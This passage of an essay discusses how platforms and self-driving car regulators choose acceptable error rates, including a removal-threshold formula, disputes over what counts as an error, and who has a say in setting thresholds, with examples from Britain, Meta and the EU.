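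Douek describes an older approach, based on American free speech law, that she calls "posts-as-trumps". Under it, platforms treat each post as an exercise of the speaker's rights and check whether it falls into a forbidden category. She argues that platforms have in practice moved to two other principles. Under proportionality, they weigh free speech against interests such as safety and privacy, and need a stronger justification for a more severe restriction. Under probability, they accept that they will enforce any rule imperfectly and choose which errors they would rather make. During the pandemic, for example, platforms knowingly accepted more mistakes because they thought leaving false medical claims online would be worse.

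A simple formula shows what such a choice involves. Suppose software estimates that a post has a probability p of breaking a rule. Removing it does less expected harm than leaving it up if:

p > cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed violation)

If missing a post that urges someone to kill themselves is nine times as bad as removing an innocent one, the platform should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being such a message. If wrongly removing a political joke is four times as bad as missing a mild insult, the platform should remove a post only when the chance that it is an insult exceeds 80%. The same reasoning applies to a car deciding whether to brake for something that could be a child or a plastic bag.

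Douek's argument weakens the case that nobody can certify contested judgements. An assessor could certify a platform without everyone agreeing about every post, as long as people agreed on how many mistakes of each kind the platform may make and the assessor checked that it stayed within those limits.

However, an assessor can't count mistakes without deciding which decisions were mistaken. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts. Reviewers agree that 500 of the removals were wrong and are evenly split on another 1,500. The error rate is 5% if none of the split cases count as errors and 20% if they all do, so people could disagree about whether the platform had met a limit of 10%. Douek's approach therefore works best where people agree on what a mistake is. They agree about the blocked mask makers, most spam and nearly all car crashes, but less often about hate speech.

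### Who gets a say?

The two kinds of error in the formula also harm different people. A wrongful removal harms the person whose joke disappears, and a missed insult harms its target. A company that decides one error is four times as bad as the other is settling a conflict between these two people. One objection to Douek's approach is that an error rate chosen this way is legitimate only if the people the errors will affect had some say in it.

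Douek writes that most questions about rules for online speech have no right answer, so public acceptance of the rules depends especially on how platforms make them. She also wants companies to be more open about their reasoning and error rates. But openness only lets people see a company's choices. Meta could publish every threshold it uses without letting anyone outside the company change one.

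*Rejecting acceptance*, a paper on public engagement with self-driving vehicles, makes a related criticism. It describes a common model in which people learn about the technology, come to accept it and then use it, which treats them as users rather than citizens. The surveys on safety thresholds mostly fit that model, because they ask what would persuade people to ride in the cars. Shariff and his colleagues suggest that the industry might do better to advertise convenience instead of safety. A resident of Austin may have no interest in riding in a robotaxi but still want a say in whether robotaxis drive past a school at pick-up time.

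British drivers and pedestrians have had more of a say than most. Parliament voted for the careful and competent standard, and the government consulted the public on the principles and commissioned workshops that included people who don't drive. But the workshops took place after Parliament had written the standard into law, so participants could influence how it is interpreted more than how strict it is. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the Act only requires the minister to consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety, and lets the minister choose which ones.

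People can also have a say in a standard and still not get the one they want. The 39% who opposed this one still have to share the road with the cars. A standard can be legitimate without everyone's agreement, as speed limits are. A more reasonable test is whether people had a fair chance to influence the decision and can try to change it later. Britain's rules for self-driving cars arguably pass, since voters can remove the government that sets the standard.

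People may not want to make such decisions themselves. Workshop participants thought the government should set the standard and independent bodies should check it, and they distrusted information from manufacturers. In the American moderation experiment, the jury of ordinary users scored lower than the experts. But that experiment was about decisions on single posts, and people who prefer experts to apply a rule may still want to help write it.

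Leaving the choice to an elected government works less well for speech than for driving. A minister who decided how many lawful political posts a platform could wrongly remove would have an obvious conflict of interest, which few people worry about when a minister sets a following distance for cars. Britain's accuracy standards avoid most of this problem because they apply only to terrorism and child sexual abuse content, although even terrorism has disputed cases. For lawful speech, the alternatives are an unelected company or a new body that people on all sides would trust. The Oversight Board is an attempt at such a body, but it rules on selected cases and doesn't set Meta's thresholds.

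A platform's rules also apply to people whom no single government represents. Parliament can speak for British road users, but Facebook's software moderates posts in Kenya, Colombia and Pakistan under rules that a company in California wrote. Users there can appeal against a removal, but they have no vote on how cautious the software should be.

Even a fair vote could produce an unfair error rate. Suppose 90% of a platform's users write in a language where the platform wrongly removes 1% of their posts, and the rest write in one where it wrongly removes 11%. The average is 2%, and a large majority might approve it. Under the draft British principles, a self-driving car should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. The EU's requirement to report accuracy by language gives some similar protection online, but it covers only the EU's official languages, which don't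 include Arabic.
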